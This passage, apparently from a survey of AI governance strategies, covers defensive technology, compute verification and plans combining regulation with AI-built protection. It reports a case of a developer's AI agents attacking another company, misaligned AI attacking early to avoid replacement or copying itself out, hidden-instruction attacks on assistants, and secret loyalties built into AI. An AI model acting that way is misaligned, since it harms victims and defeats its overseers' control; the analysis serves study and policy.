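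One practical advantage of d/acc is that it doesn't require governments to agree with each other. A country that cleans the air in its hospitals benefits whether or not its rivals do the same, and it benefits even if AI never attacks, because cleaner air reduces the spread of influenza. The defenses also work against any attacker, including those that partial regulation doesn't cover.

Bengio and colleagues warn that developing AI for defense may also speed up attack, because the same ability often serves both. An AI that finds software flaws for programmers to repair can also find them for thieves. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* doubts that faster defensive technology will do much to stop great powers from using such weapons. It argues that people who worry about catastrophes put too much effort into this technology and too little into political institutions that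 investigate and stop threats and maintain alliances.

Companies and governments already spend a lot on computer security and medicine, as Barten and Martin note, and will use AI there without being asked. Extra money probably helps most with protections that few customers will pay for, such as defenses against a pathogen that does not exist yet.

### Evidence from computer security

In computer security, people can already watch AI attack and defend. In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network where a complete takeover required 32 steps. Some of the strongest models completed all 32 in some attempts. But no security staff were monitoring the network, so the test shows only how well AI attacks an undefended network.

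Active defenders could make a large difference to such a long attack. A model with a 97% chance of completing each of the 32 steps would finish the attack 38% of the time. If defenders also had a 5% chance of catching it at each step, it would finish only 7% of the time. Each additional step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack. However, AI makes it easy to try again, and ten independent attempts would raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 7% to 53%.

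In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered selected organizations early access to their strongest models for cybersecurity, to help them find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In terms of the table for a program with 100 flaws, early access raises D while A stays low. It helps only the organizations that get access or install the repairs others have made.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long such repairs might take. They study attacks on AI systems themselves, for example a document with hidden instructions that make an AI assistant reveal private data. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given one that still works. If every repair works and lasts, the chance that some attack still works after t rounds is at most

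N × (1 − ε)^t.

If there were 10,000 possible attacks and each daily test had a 1% chance of finding any given one, developers could be 99% sure they had blocked them all after 1,382 days. If the tests were ten times as likely to find each attack, 139 days would be enough. With the original tests, ten times as many possible attacks would add only 230 days. Better testing therefore matters much more than having fewer possible attacks.

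The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the AI can read longer documents or use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that developers can still eventually block every particular attack, but there may always be others that work. If five new attacks become possible every day and developers find and block 10% of the open ones daily, the number of open attacks settles at about 5/0.1 = 50. Developers can halve that number by finding twice the share of open attacks each day, or by adding new features half as fast.

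Repairs may not last either, since further training can weaken an AI's earlier safeguards. Developers therefore have to retest old attacks after each update, which leaves less time to find new ones.

Majumdar and Chavan also find in their simulations that faster repair can shorten break-ins without making them rarer. Shorter break-ins help a company that loses money each day its systems are down, but they help much less against an AI that needs only an hour to copy itself elsewhere.

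In their model, a defender can also invest enough to make attacking unprofitable. This may deter criminals, but Barten and Martin argue that it might not deter a misaligned AI. If the AI expects its developer to replace it within months, even a small chance of success may look better than waiting. Such an AI could attack early and fail, which would at least warn people.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly defenders responded to a real attack by AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and press accounts of it, the timeline was as follows:

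- July 11 to 13: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- July 20: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- August 26: OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on what happened.

The victim made the attack public three days after it ended, while OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI was eventually able to contain the agents, and it later paused some of its training. OpenAI's discovery came nine days after the attack began, which was fast enough for an attack on one company but would have been far too slow against an AI trying to disable power grids and communications within hours. One case can't establish how fast defenders usually are, but it suggests that AI developers need to watch their own agents at least as closely as outsiders do.

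### Evidence from biology

Defenders are probably in a worse position in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase that advantage. Barten and Martin also rate biology as strongly favoring offense, although they call their ratings speculative. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks for later research, so their finding that enough investment eventually helps defenders may not apply to them.

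A better AI does not always provide a better defense. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. An attacker needs to find one substance that harms people, but a defender has to find a treatment that stops that substance, is safe, and reaches patients in time.

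Measuring how much AI helps an attacker is difficult. In the most direct test so far, a randomized trial in mid-2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet-only group (about 7%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

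With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. But it suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, perhaps because laboratory work requires manual skill that people can't get from instructions. Much stronger models have appeared since, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial of them. The trial also studied novices using AI assistants, and their lack of skill would not limit a misaligned AI, which might hire or deceive trained biologists.

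Defenders can try to stop a pathogen before anyone makes it. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, but most countries do not require this, so an attacker can look for a supplier that does not check. Screening therefore needs to cover every supplier in every country, much as a ban on AI would need to cover every developer. Even suppliers that screen may miss a designed sequence, because it may resemble nothing on the lists.

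If a pathogen does spread, defenders can reduce the damage by detecting it early. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater and samples from travelers. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means facing an eighth as many cases. But few places routinely screen for unknown pathogens, and a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill could be widespread before doctors have a reason to look.

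Cleaning the air does not require identifying the pathogen. Filters remove particles, and lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light inactivate airborne germs at wavelengths that barely penetrate human skin. Both exist, but most buildings have no such lamps and too little filtration.

Such measures can stop an epidemic even though each of them is imperfect. If each infected person would infect three others, transmission must fall by more than two thirds for the outbreak to shrink. Two independent measures that each halve transmission are enough, because they reduce the number from 3 to 0.75. If each infected person would infect ten others, transmission must fall by more than 90%, and four such measures would achieve this by reducing the number to about 0.6. Layers work better against outbreaks than against hackers because an outbreak dies out even when some infections get through.

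These defenses have limits. Clean indoor air does little against a disease that spreads through food or insects, and it would not protect people from mirror bacteria living in soil and water. An attacker could also release several pathogens at once. The commenter's idea of completely blocking biological weapons would require barriers and sterilization almost everywhere, so it depends on the enormous wealth his argument assumes.

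### How long defenders have

Defenders have the most time while only a few companies have a dangerous ability and keep it under control. They lose that advantage once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate is for general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology might be shorter or longer.

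Suppose organizations repair half of their remaining unprotected systems every two months. After four months, a quarter of the systems would still be unprotected. If selected defenders everywhere got access three months before a closed model's release, they would have seven months in total, and about 9% would remain unprotected. After a year, less than 2% would. Software companies may be able to move faster, but replacing the ventilation in a country's buildings takes years, so four months would make almost no difference.

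Regulation could lengthen this period by requiring developers to give defenders early access, protect their models from theft, and hold back open-weight releases if tests find dangerous abilities. Governments could also restrict distillation, which helps weaker developers catch up. Buterin later went further and suggested that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. Each of these measures would require much less of governments than a permanent ban, because it only has to last until the defenses are in place.

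One country's rules would not be enough, since many of the best open-weight models come from China and most of the best closed ones from the United States. A delay also holds back defenders, because security researchers and small companies use open-weight models to protect themselves.

Extra months help only in fields where a stronger model can protect people from a weaker one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that the leaders' advantage may disappear when AI approaches the limit of what is possible in a field. Later attackers then have tools about as good as the defenders', and the outcome depends on whether the field favors attack. In software, defenders may by then have fixed nearly all vulnerabilities. If biology still favors attackers, people would need to restrict access to the dangerous tools for as long as it does.

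## Using AI to enforce the rules, and the danger of concentrated power

Keeping dangerous tools away from people for years takes a lot of inspection, and AI could do much of that work. It could search satellite images for hidden data centers, monitor how chips are used and read a laboratory's code. But a government that can find and stop every dangerous AI project could use the same tools against its opponents.

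### Finding undeclared data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of hardware limits into three tasks: preventing rule violations on monitored chips, getting new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a dangerous system needs far less compute than it would today, because inspectors can track each chip. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to check.

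Without any special powers, researchers at Epoch AI have already used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although they looked only for large facilities. They also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. If one in a thousand of the other 4.5 million were in a secret project, those 4,500 chips would be enough for about 280 clusters of 16 chips, the MIRI draft's limit.

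Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. At the same power per chip, a cluster of 16 needs 16 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful home car charger. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, and its search misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

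AI could combine weak clues from images, electricity records and chip sales for every building in a country, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose a million buildings could hold a small data center and 100 of them hide one. A program that detects 95% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would flag 95 data centers and about 10,000 other buildings. Inspectors would have to enter more than 100 buildings for each data center they found.

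*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to detect rogue data centers. Tracking does not help with chips that have already disappeared. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. He expects whistleblowers and spies to work best against secret projects.

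Other governments would also have to believe the evidence. If a state accuses a rival based on its own AI's analysis, other governments have to trust both the AI and the data it used. They can check satellite images by taking their own.

### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale use of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more research and testing.

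Programs that classify workloads are among the most mature tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But those results came from cooperative cloud systems, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

Meters built into chips to count calculations would be harder to fool. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, a compute cap with a thousandfold safety margin would have stopped working by then.

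Inspectors also have to keep people from using finished models for forbidden research. Scher suggests having AI screen all prompts to monitored models and all their outputs. Companies already screen their own models for some kinds of misuse, but proving to a foreign inspector that no conversation escapes the screening would be much harder. AI could also read the code of each training run on a registered cluster and look for undeclared methods. This would keep a secret laboratory from using the largest clusters to scale up its discoveries, though it would not expose the laboratory itself.

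For any of this to work, both sides must trust the chip designer not to have built in a back door, the monitoring devices to record accurately, and the AI to interpret the records correctly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to reduce the need to trust the monitoring devices. It proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a cluster that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. Someone still has to analyze the recordings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that checks that can resist highly capable AI may be very difficult to build.

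A late ban would need more intrusive inspection than an early one. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them.

### Inspecting a rival's models without learning its secrets

Arms inspectors have solved similar problems with physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside. American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads without opening the missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

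Scher proposes that an AI inspector read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and tell human inspectors only whether it found forbidden research. AI tools that review code for bugs are already common, so an AI could plausibly do the reading. The unsolved problem is proving that the right program reviewed all the code, that nobody tricked it, and that it did not sabotage the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest doing such work on small clusters that both sides physically guard, but these clusters would still have to be built.

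Even an honest inspector leaks some information. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 answers reveal at most 125 bytes. That is far too little to steal a trained model, but enough for a sentence of about 20 words, which might describe a valuable new training method. The parties would therefore have to limit both the number of questions and who may choose them.

### Forecasting danger and helping rivals negotiate

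Regulators could use AI to forecast when models will gain a dangerous ability or whether a rival is about to leave a treaty. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still beat language models on its ForecastBench test, and projected that the models would catch up around late 2026. But a good record on elections and prices is weak evidence that a model can forecast an AI takeover, because nobody can score forecasts of something that has never happened. A government could also choose whichever model gave it the most convenient forecast.

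AI has shown some skill at bargaining too. In 2022, Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players who completed more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers found that people preferred an AI mediator's summary of their group's shared views to a human mediator's summary 56% of the time. The participants had much less at stake than governments that expect each other to cheat.

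An AI mediator could be most useful when each side is hiding how much it would accept. Both sides could tell it their real limits, and it would reveal only whether a deal was possible. They would have to trust it as much as they would trust an AI that inspected their laboratories. They would also have to worry that a mediator that secretly favored one side could persuade the other to accept a bad treaty.

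### How close this comes to a pivotal act

Barten described a pivotal act by a state as an extreme and illegal form of regulation, and thought that enforcing hardware rules with aligned AI would come close to a pivotal act but would probably be legal. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* explains that gathering AI chips in declared facilities also makes it easier for other parties to destroy them if a member keeps breaking the treaty. Enforcement could therefore come close to a pivotal act, with members destroying one country's chips much as Yudkowsky's nanomachines would destroy everyone's.

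The main difference between a government and a laboratory is that only the government has a mandate. A laboratory carrying out a pivotal act would give no warning and hear no appeal, whereas a legislature can pass the enforcement law, courts can review it, and voters can replace the people who run it. States that join a treaty also know beforehand what it forbids and what will happen if they break it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, proposes an international body that would audit disputed cases and respond to serious violations with steps such as export controls and loss of access to shared computing power.

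Consent also reduces how capable the AI has to be. If owners register their chips and let inspectors in, the inspectors need AI that can read images and code, and people can check much of its work. This kind of enforcement can begin with existing systems, and a data center closed by mistake can reopen. Yudkowsky's argument that weak AI cannot do anything pivotal has less force here because it assumes that capable opponents are resisting.

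A state that never agreed to the rules will resist their enforcement. Its people did not elect the enforcers, and foreign law does not protect them from a missile. If the state has nuclear weapons, stopping it by force without risking nuclear war would take overwhelming military superiority, and an AI able to provide that is about as dangerous as one able to perform a pivotal act. Someone would also have to control the enforcement system for as long as the danger lasted. Yudkowsky's questions about Critch's "AI immune system" apply here too.

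### Whether lasting enforcement leads to tyranny

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon in a kitchen from ordinary materials. To survive, governments would have to stop nearly every attempt, everywhere in the world, before it happened. Bostrom described an extreme solution, a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. AI would analyze the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behavior. He used the example to show what protection might require in such a world, and acknowledged that the same system could help a despot.

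A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* raised a similar objection, telling Barten that any regime able to prevent unauthorized AI permanently would have to be extraordinarily stable, so nobody could remove it if it became oppressive. The commenter thought such a regime would probably sacrifice most of the future's value unless the people in charge were purely altruistic.

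Barten replied that he was much less pessimistic. He expected people to keep their democracies, freedom of expression and freedom to travel. Some companies and researchers would be unable to do things they wanted, but that is true of much ordinary regulation.

The commenter answered that democracies divide power because they cannot rely on leaders to be good. They argued that preventing rebellion for centuries would take so much surveillance that this division of power could not last. They could not imagine an institution that could stop unaligned AGI forever but could not silence dissidents or enrich its leaders, though they granted that accepting this danger might be necessary for survival.

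Barten's reply is convincing as long as a dangerous system needs thousands of chips, because inspecting a few hundred large data centers affects ordinary people no more than inspecting nuclear power plants does. His reply becomes much less convincing if progress in algorithms lets people build such a system on a few chips at home, since inspectors would then have to watch private computers. Carlsmith adds that being highly confident that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance much more frightening than controls on chips. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the possible misuses of his methods.

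The length of the ban also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban removes a 1% yearly risk of takeover but has a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny. After 20 years, the chance of tyranny is about 10%, compared with an 18% chance of takeover without the ban. After a century, the chance of tyranny is 39% and the chance of takeover is 63%. The ban is still the better choice if the two outcomes are equally bad, but it does not make the future secure, because the yearly risk of tyranny never falls.

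### Why international control tends to concentrate power

Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, but Carlsmith notes that no neutral body can do this between rival states. He therefore expects international restraint to push AI development toward either one shared project or one dominant state that imposes the rules on everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory.

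Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance. He also points out that AI development without restraint may concentrate power in a company or a government, and that a slowdown would give people time to strengthen checks on both. Rejecting enforcement would therefore not remove the danger of tyranny.

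AI enforcers would add a danger that earlier police and armies did not have. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain that people who seize power have always needed others to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or warn the public. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI no longer needs their cooperation. The paper also warns that someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that many institutions use, or that a small group could keep the most powerful abilities for itself. An enforcement agency that ran one approved model and denied strong AI to everyone else would be an obvious target for anyone trying to seize power in these ways.

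Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI replaces all but ten of the officials, that chance rises to about 90%. Copies of one AI model will probably all make the same choice, so they do not provide 990 separate chances of a refusal.

Replacing human researchers with AI also makes inspection harder. Whistleblowers are one of the best ways to find a secret AI project, but if AI does nearly all the research, there are very few people who could report it.

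### Safeguards against a determined government

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats control over AI developers as a matter of which people and institutions can refuse them. An enforcement body also needs people who can refuse it and whose refusal it cannot override.

One approach is to divide control among countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an organization modeled on Intelsat, which ran the first international communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the eight other founding members would together hold 15%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including enforcement, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the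 data centers, and each country would hold an encrypted part of the AI model.

These rules would restrain an American government only if it wanted to keep its partners. Otherwise, it could send troops to the data centers on its own soil, which would hold half of the project's computing power, and disconnect the switches. Splitting the model protects it in storage, but running it normally requires combining the parts, and soldiers could take it then. Forethought's author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own share of the chips. The other founders could then keep their chips from an American government that seized the project, but could not disable the chips it already had.

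A separate 2026 proposal would put most of the world's frontier computing power under an international body. A large minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the computers against the body's wishes, and states with the means could bomb its remote data centers as a last resort. Requiring a group protects the body from a single reckless member. If each of ten members had its own switch and an independent 2% chance of misusing it each year, at least one would do so in about 18% of years. If three had to act together, misuse would happen in fewer than 0.1% of years.

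The drawback is that a government could seize the body more easily, because it would need seven other members to stand aside instead of all nine. It could bribe them, threaten them or wait until their economies depended so much on the AI that switching it off would ruin them. The threat of bombing is harder to remove, but it may start a war, and it is useless once the government has copied the model to a place nobody can find.

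Another safeguard is to change whom the AI obeys. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier or official would. Forethought would similarly forbid the project's AI from being loyal to any one country or person. These rules could stop an official from using the AI to arrest opponents without a legal basis. They would help much less against a government that controls the legislature and the courts, because it could make the arrests legal. Such a government could also retrain the AI, unless other people control the training and can check for hidden loyalties. Checking for them is difficult for the same reasons as inspecting a rival's model.

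Narrow mandates are meant to keep the enforcement system from being useful for anything else. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. An inspector that looks only at such operations learns little about private citizens. As smaller clusters become dangerous, though, there will be pressure to inspect them too. A government could also tell an AI that reads documents for forbidden research to look for forbidden opinions too. A device that only measures a data center's power use would be harder to use against dissidents.

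Carlsmith suggests expiry dates, public reporting and oversight by several independent bodies. Forethought would make its treaty temporary and require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expiry date forces supporters to make their case again. It also ends an unpopular program, unless the government is willing to break the law to continue it.

Engineers might be able to build expiry into the hardware. Some proposed chips would stop working unless they regularly received a new digital license. If the enforcement body's AI ran on such chips, and several countries had to renew the licenses each month, a government that seized the data centers would have only weeks to defeat the locks or find other chips before the system stopped. But a country in a diplomatic quarrel could also refuse to renew the licenses, which would shut down the inspections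 and the ban that depends on them.

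## Plans that combine regulation with AI-built protection

A permanent ban needs inspectors, and countries willing to support them, for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI. Martin and others who combine regulation with AI-built protection hope to make the rules temporary. Governments would first slow AI development, perhaps with a waiting period between models or with the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and people would use the extra time to do safety research and build defenses.

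Some of this work makes the next rules easier to enforce. For example, AI that finds security flaws can test whether an operator could tamper with the meters that inspectors rely on. If the meters pass, rival governments can agree to a stricter limit that they would not have trusted each other to keep before. That gives people more time for this work, and the cycle repeats until the yearly risk is low enough for governments to relax the rules.

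Carlsmith calls this kind of success a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He takes the idea from Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that "no particular act needs to be pivotal in order to greatly reduce the risk". Christiano added that searching for a single act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI labs should do. Carlsmith also thinks talk of pivotal acts often assumes the world is doomed unless somebody saves it, which he does not take for granted.

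### Thirty years in numbers

The survival formula shows what the cycle is worth if it works. Suppose regulation alone holds the yearly risk of takeover at 0.5% for ten years. Cheaper training methods and hidden chips then begin to defeat the rules, and the risk doubles every five years. Over thirty years the risk adds up to

0.005 × 10 + 0.005 × (5 / ln 2) × (2⁴ − 1) ≈ 0.59,

so the chance of survival is exp(−0.59), or about 55%.

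A combined plan may be more dangerous at first, because people run powerful AI to do the protective work. Suppose its risk starts at 1% a year and halves every five years. The sum is then

0.01 × (5 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁶) ≈ 0.071,

and the chance of survival is about 93%.

For the first eleven years, regulation alone gives better odds of survival, so a government that plans only a decade ahead would reject the combined plan. But by the thirtieth year, the yearly risk under regulation alone has reached 8%, and ten more years would cut the chance of survival to about 10%. Under the combined plan, the yearly risk has by then fallen below 0.02%, so nearly all the danger has passed.

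If AI advances so fast that humanity faces a 25% risk of takeover before either plan begins, the chance of survival falls to 70% under the combined plan and 42% under regulation alone. All these rates are invented. The example also assumes that protective work would make the risk fall, which supporters of a combined plan have to show.

### Karnofsky's race through a minefield

Karnofsky compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield where a single mine could kill everyone. He hopes the cautious developers can together keep the careless ones from deploying dangerous AI, or stop that AI before it causes a catastrophe.

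In a more detailed version of the plan, Karnofsky imagines a leading company called Magma. It expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. He also imagines an international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body created by treaty.

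Magma first uses its lead to work on alignment and to protect its models from theft. It makes deals with competitors, or even merges with them, so that they feel less pressure to race. It publishes evidence about the danger and about which safety methods work, but withholds anything that would help a careless developer catch up. Meanwhile, the agency monitors other companies and presses them to take similar precautions.

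The second phase begins when Magma has AI that is powerful and reliably aligned. Magma then offers products that repair software and detect rogue systems, while the agency uses the AI to enforce safety standards. Karnofsky suggests that states might receive some of these products only if they let the agency monitor, and possibly shut down, AI projects on their territory. This would give a reluctant government a reason other than fear of AI to accept inspection.

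At the start, this plan requires much less of governments than a treaty does. Karnofsky describes how voluntary rules could develop into stricter ones. First, researchers agree on tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies promise not to build or release systems that fail them. New companies make the same promise because employees and investors expect it. Governments later turn the promises into laws and treaties, and use sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force against projects that refuse to comply.

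Events have followed this path only partway, because Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and the White House accord is voluntary. Voluntary promises are a weak basis for law if companies withdraw them when competition gets harder.

Karnofsky's story also assumes that Magma and the agency act well and trust each other. If their safer AI can't contain everyone else's, the agency asks governments to suppress AI development worldwide by any means necessary. Karnofsky worries that a government might respond by deploying its own AI before its rivals could. He can also imagine that, if someone else is about to deploy something worse, Magma might as a last resort deploy AI that could cause a catastrophe. The plan has then become a pivotal act, and he warns that Magma would be biased toward believing the world is better off if it deploys first.

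### Success without much competence

Karnofsky thinks humanity still has a chance if people carry out this plan badly. In *Success without dignity*, he puts the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no surprising insights. AI of roughly human ability might be cheap and easy to align, in which case aligned systems would greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

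These systems could then bring about any of three changes:

- they find a cheap alignment method that also works for much stronger AI, and most developers adopt it;
- they demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring;
- they change the situation in some other decisive way, for example by making computers secure enough to contain even extremely capable AI.

Karnofsky thinks safety research may have to keep up with capability research only briefly, since one convincing demonstration or one lasting solution could be enough. If each of the three changes had an independent 30% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 66%.

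The story can also fail in three ways. AI might pass human ability before anyone has aligned a human-level system. Even human-level AI might have ambitious goals of its own. Attack might also be so much easier than defense that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. Karnofsky considers each objection plausible but less than 50% likely. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 22%. The objections are probably related, which would raise that figure, but to no more than 60%. His estimates are therefore compatible with takeover being more likely than not, and he says he is not predicting that everything will be fine.

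### Five steps around the sweet spot

Carlsmith gives the outline of another family of plans, built around the sweet spot in which AI can help greatly with safety but can't disempower humanity:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better security and monitoring.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI systems to do their best work on safety.
4. Have them do a great deal of it.
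5. Hope that the situation is much better afterward.

Governments matter most in the second step, because a single company can stay only as long as its lead lasts. In the fourth step, Carlsmith would use AI for forecasting, negotiation, inspection and human enhancement as well as alignment research.

The fifth step has no test for whether it has succeeded. Carlsmith expects that people cannot keep superintelligent AI safe forever just by denying it opportunities to take over. If they keep building stronger systems, they will eventually enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people depend on it choosing not to. The danger there is greatest when a single system could easily take over in many ways, and smaller when many systems would have to cooperate in a difficult plan.

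The plan can therefore end with people either gaining good reasons to trust the motives of AI that could overpower them or deciding not to build such AI. The first outcome requires the final judgment about safety that Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could easily get wrong. The second requires lasting regulation, as Barten argued, though better defenses and inspection might make that regulation easier to maintain.

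Carlsmith also recognizes that the plan could do harm before it does any good. A company can defend almost any new model by claiming it will help with safety research. People may stop doing necessary work because they expect AI to do it. Even if the AI behaves as intended, people may understand less about the systems they depend on and find it harder to take back control.

### Plans graded by political support

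*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) bases its plans on how much governments and companies support safety. Less support leaves less time for safety work. The last column of the table applies the example from the section on AI-assisted research, in which building superintelligence immediately carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and faster research halves the risk every 13 months.

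| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Risk left in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong cooperation | About 10 years | 0.03% |
| B | The United States government | 1 to 3 years | 3% to 11% |
| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 12% to 18% |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company does what it can | Almost none | Close to 20% |

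Under Plan A, governments keep takeoff slow and controlled while researchers invest heavily in safety. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its few months to prepare to hand work over to AI quickly, possibly with improvised methods. Under Plan D, a small team gets only limited computing power to reduce the risk.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover range from 7% for Plan A to 75% for Plan E, which has the least support. His 7% is far higher than the 0.03% left after a decade of halving in the example, so he seems to expect problems that time alone does not solve, such as governments carrying out the plan badly or research missing something important. His figures are personal judgments, but they suggest how valuable political support could be. If campaigners raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, at the expense of Plan E, they would lower the total risk by 0.68 percentage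 points.

In late 2026, the world is closest to Plans C and D. The American lead over China of about six months is within Plan C's range, but the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is shorter than the plan's minimum. No government has provided the years that Plans A and B require.

A company that follows Plan C must decide when to use its lead. It could pause as soon as it might be unable to control a smarter system. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* instead favors accepting some risk of losing control at the earlier stages to have more time later to make the handover to AI safe. For example, if accepting a 3% risk early on reduced the risk of the handover from 20% to 12%, the chance of avoiding both disasters would rise from 80% to about 85%. But the company has to estimate these risks while its own models are doing much of the research, and it gains commercially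 from continuing.

The idea of Plan A has attracted more attention since. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, now has a hopeful counterpart from the same group, also called Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, stresses how well its contributors have predicted AI. Greenblatt, for instance, came second among 413 entries in a 2025 forecasting contest. Their record is a good reason to take their view of AI progress seriously, but it is little evidence that governments would cooperate for ten years.

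Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher prefer to put the halt first. They compared four possible futures and, according to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, favor "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work and then stop it. The essay reports that this strategy depends on fewer conditions than the other three and could succeed in more than one way.

Carlsmith also wants governments to "build the brakes", so that they can stop AI development if stronger evidence shows they must. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a combined plan can therefore work together on tracking chips and verifying how people use them, though they disagree about what should happen next. Carlsmith objects to giving up technical safety research to campaign almost entirely for a halt, because he thinks learning how to make AI safe is worthwhile even if alignment is difficult.

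### Many owners of powerful AI

By Karnofsky's third phase, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, and many people and organizations probably use advanced aligned systems. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that a cruel owner of aligned AI could secretly build up power and attack first. That warning applies to this phase, so spreading aligned AI widely could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI while increasing the risk from malicious owners.

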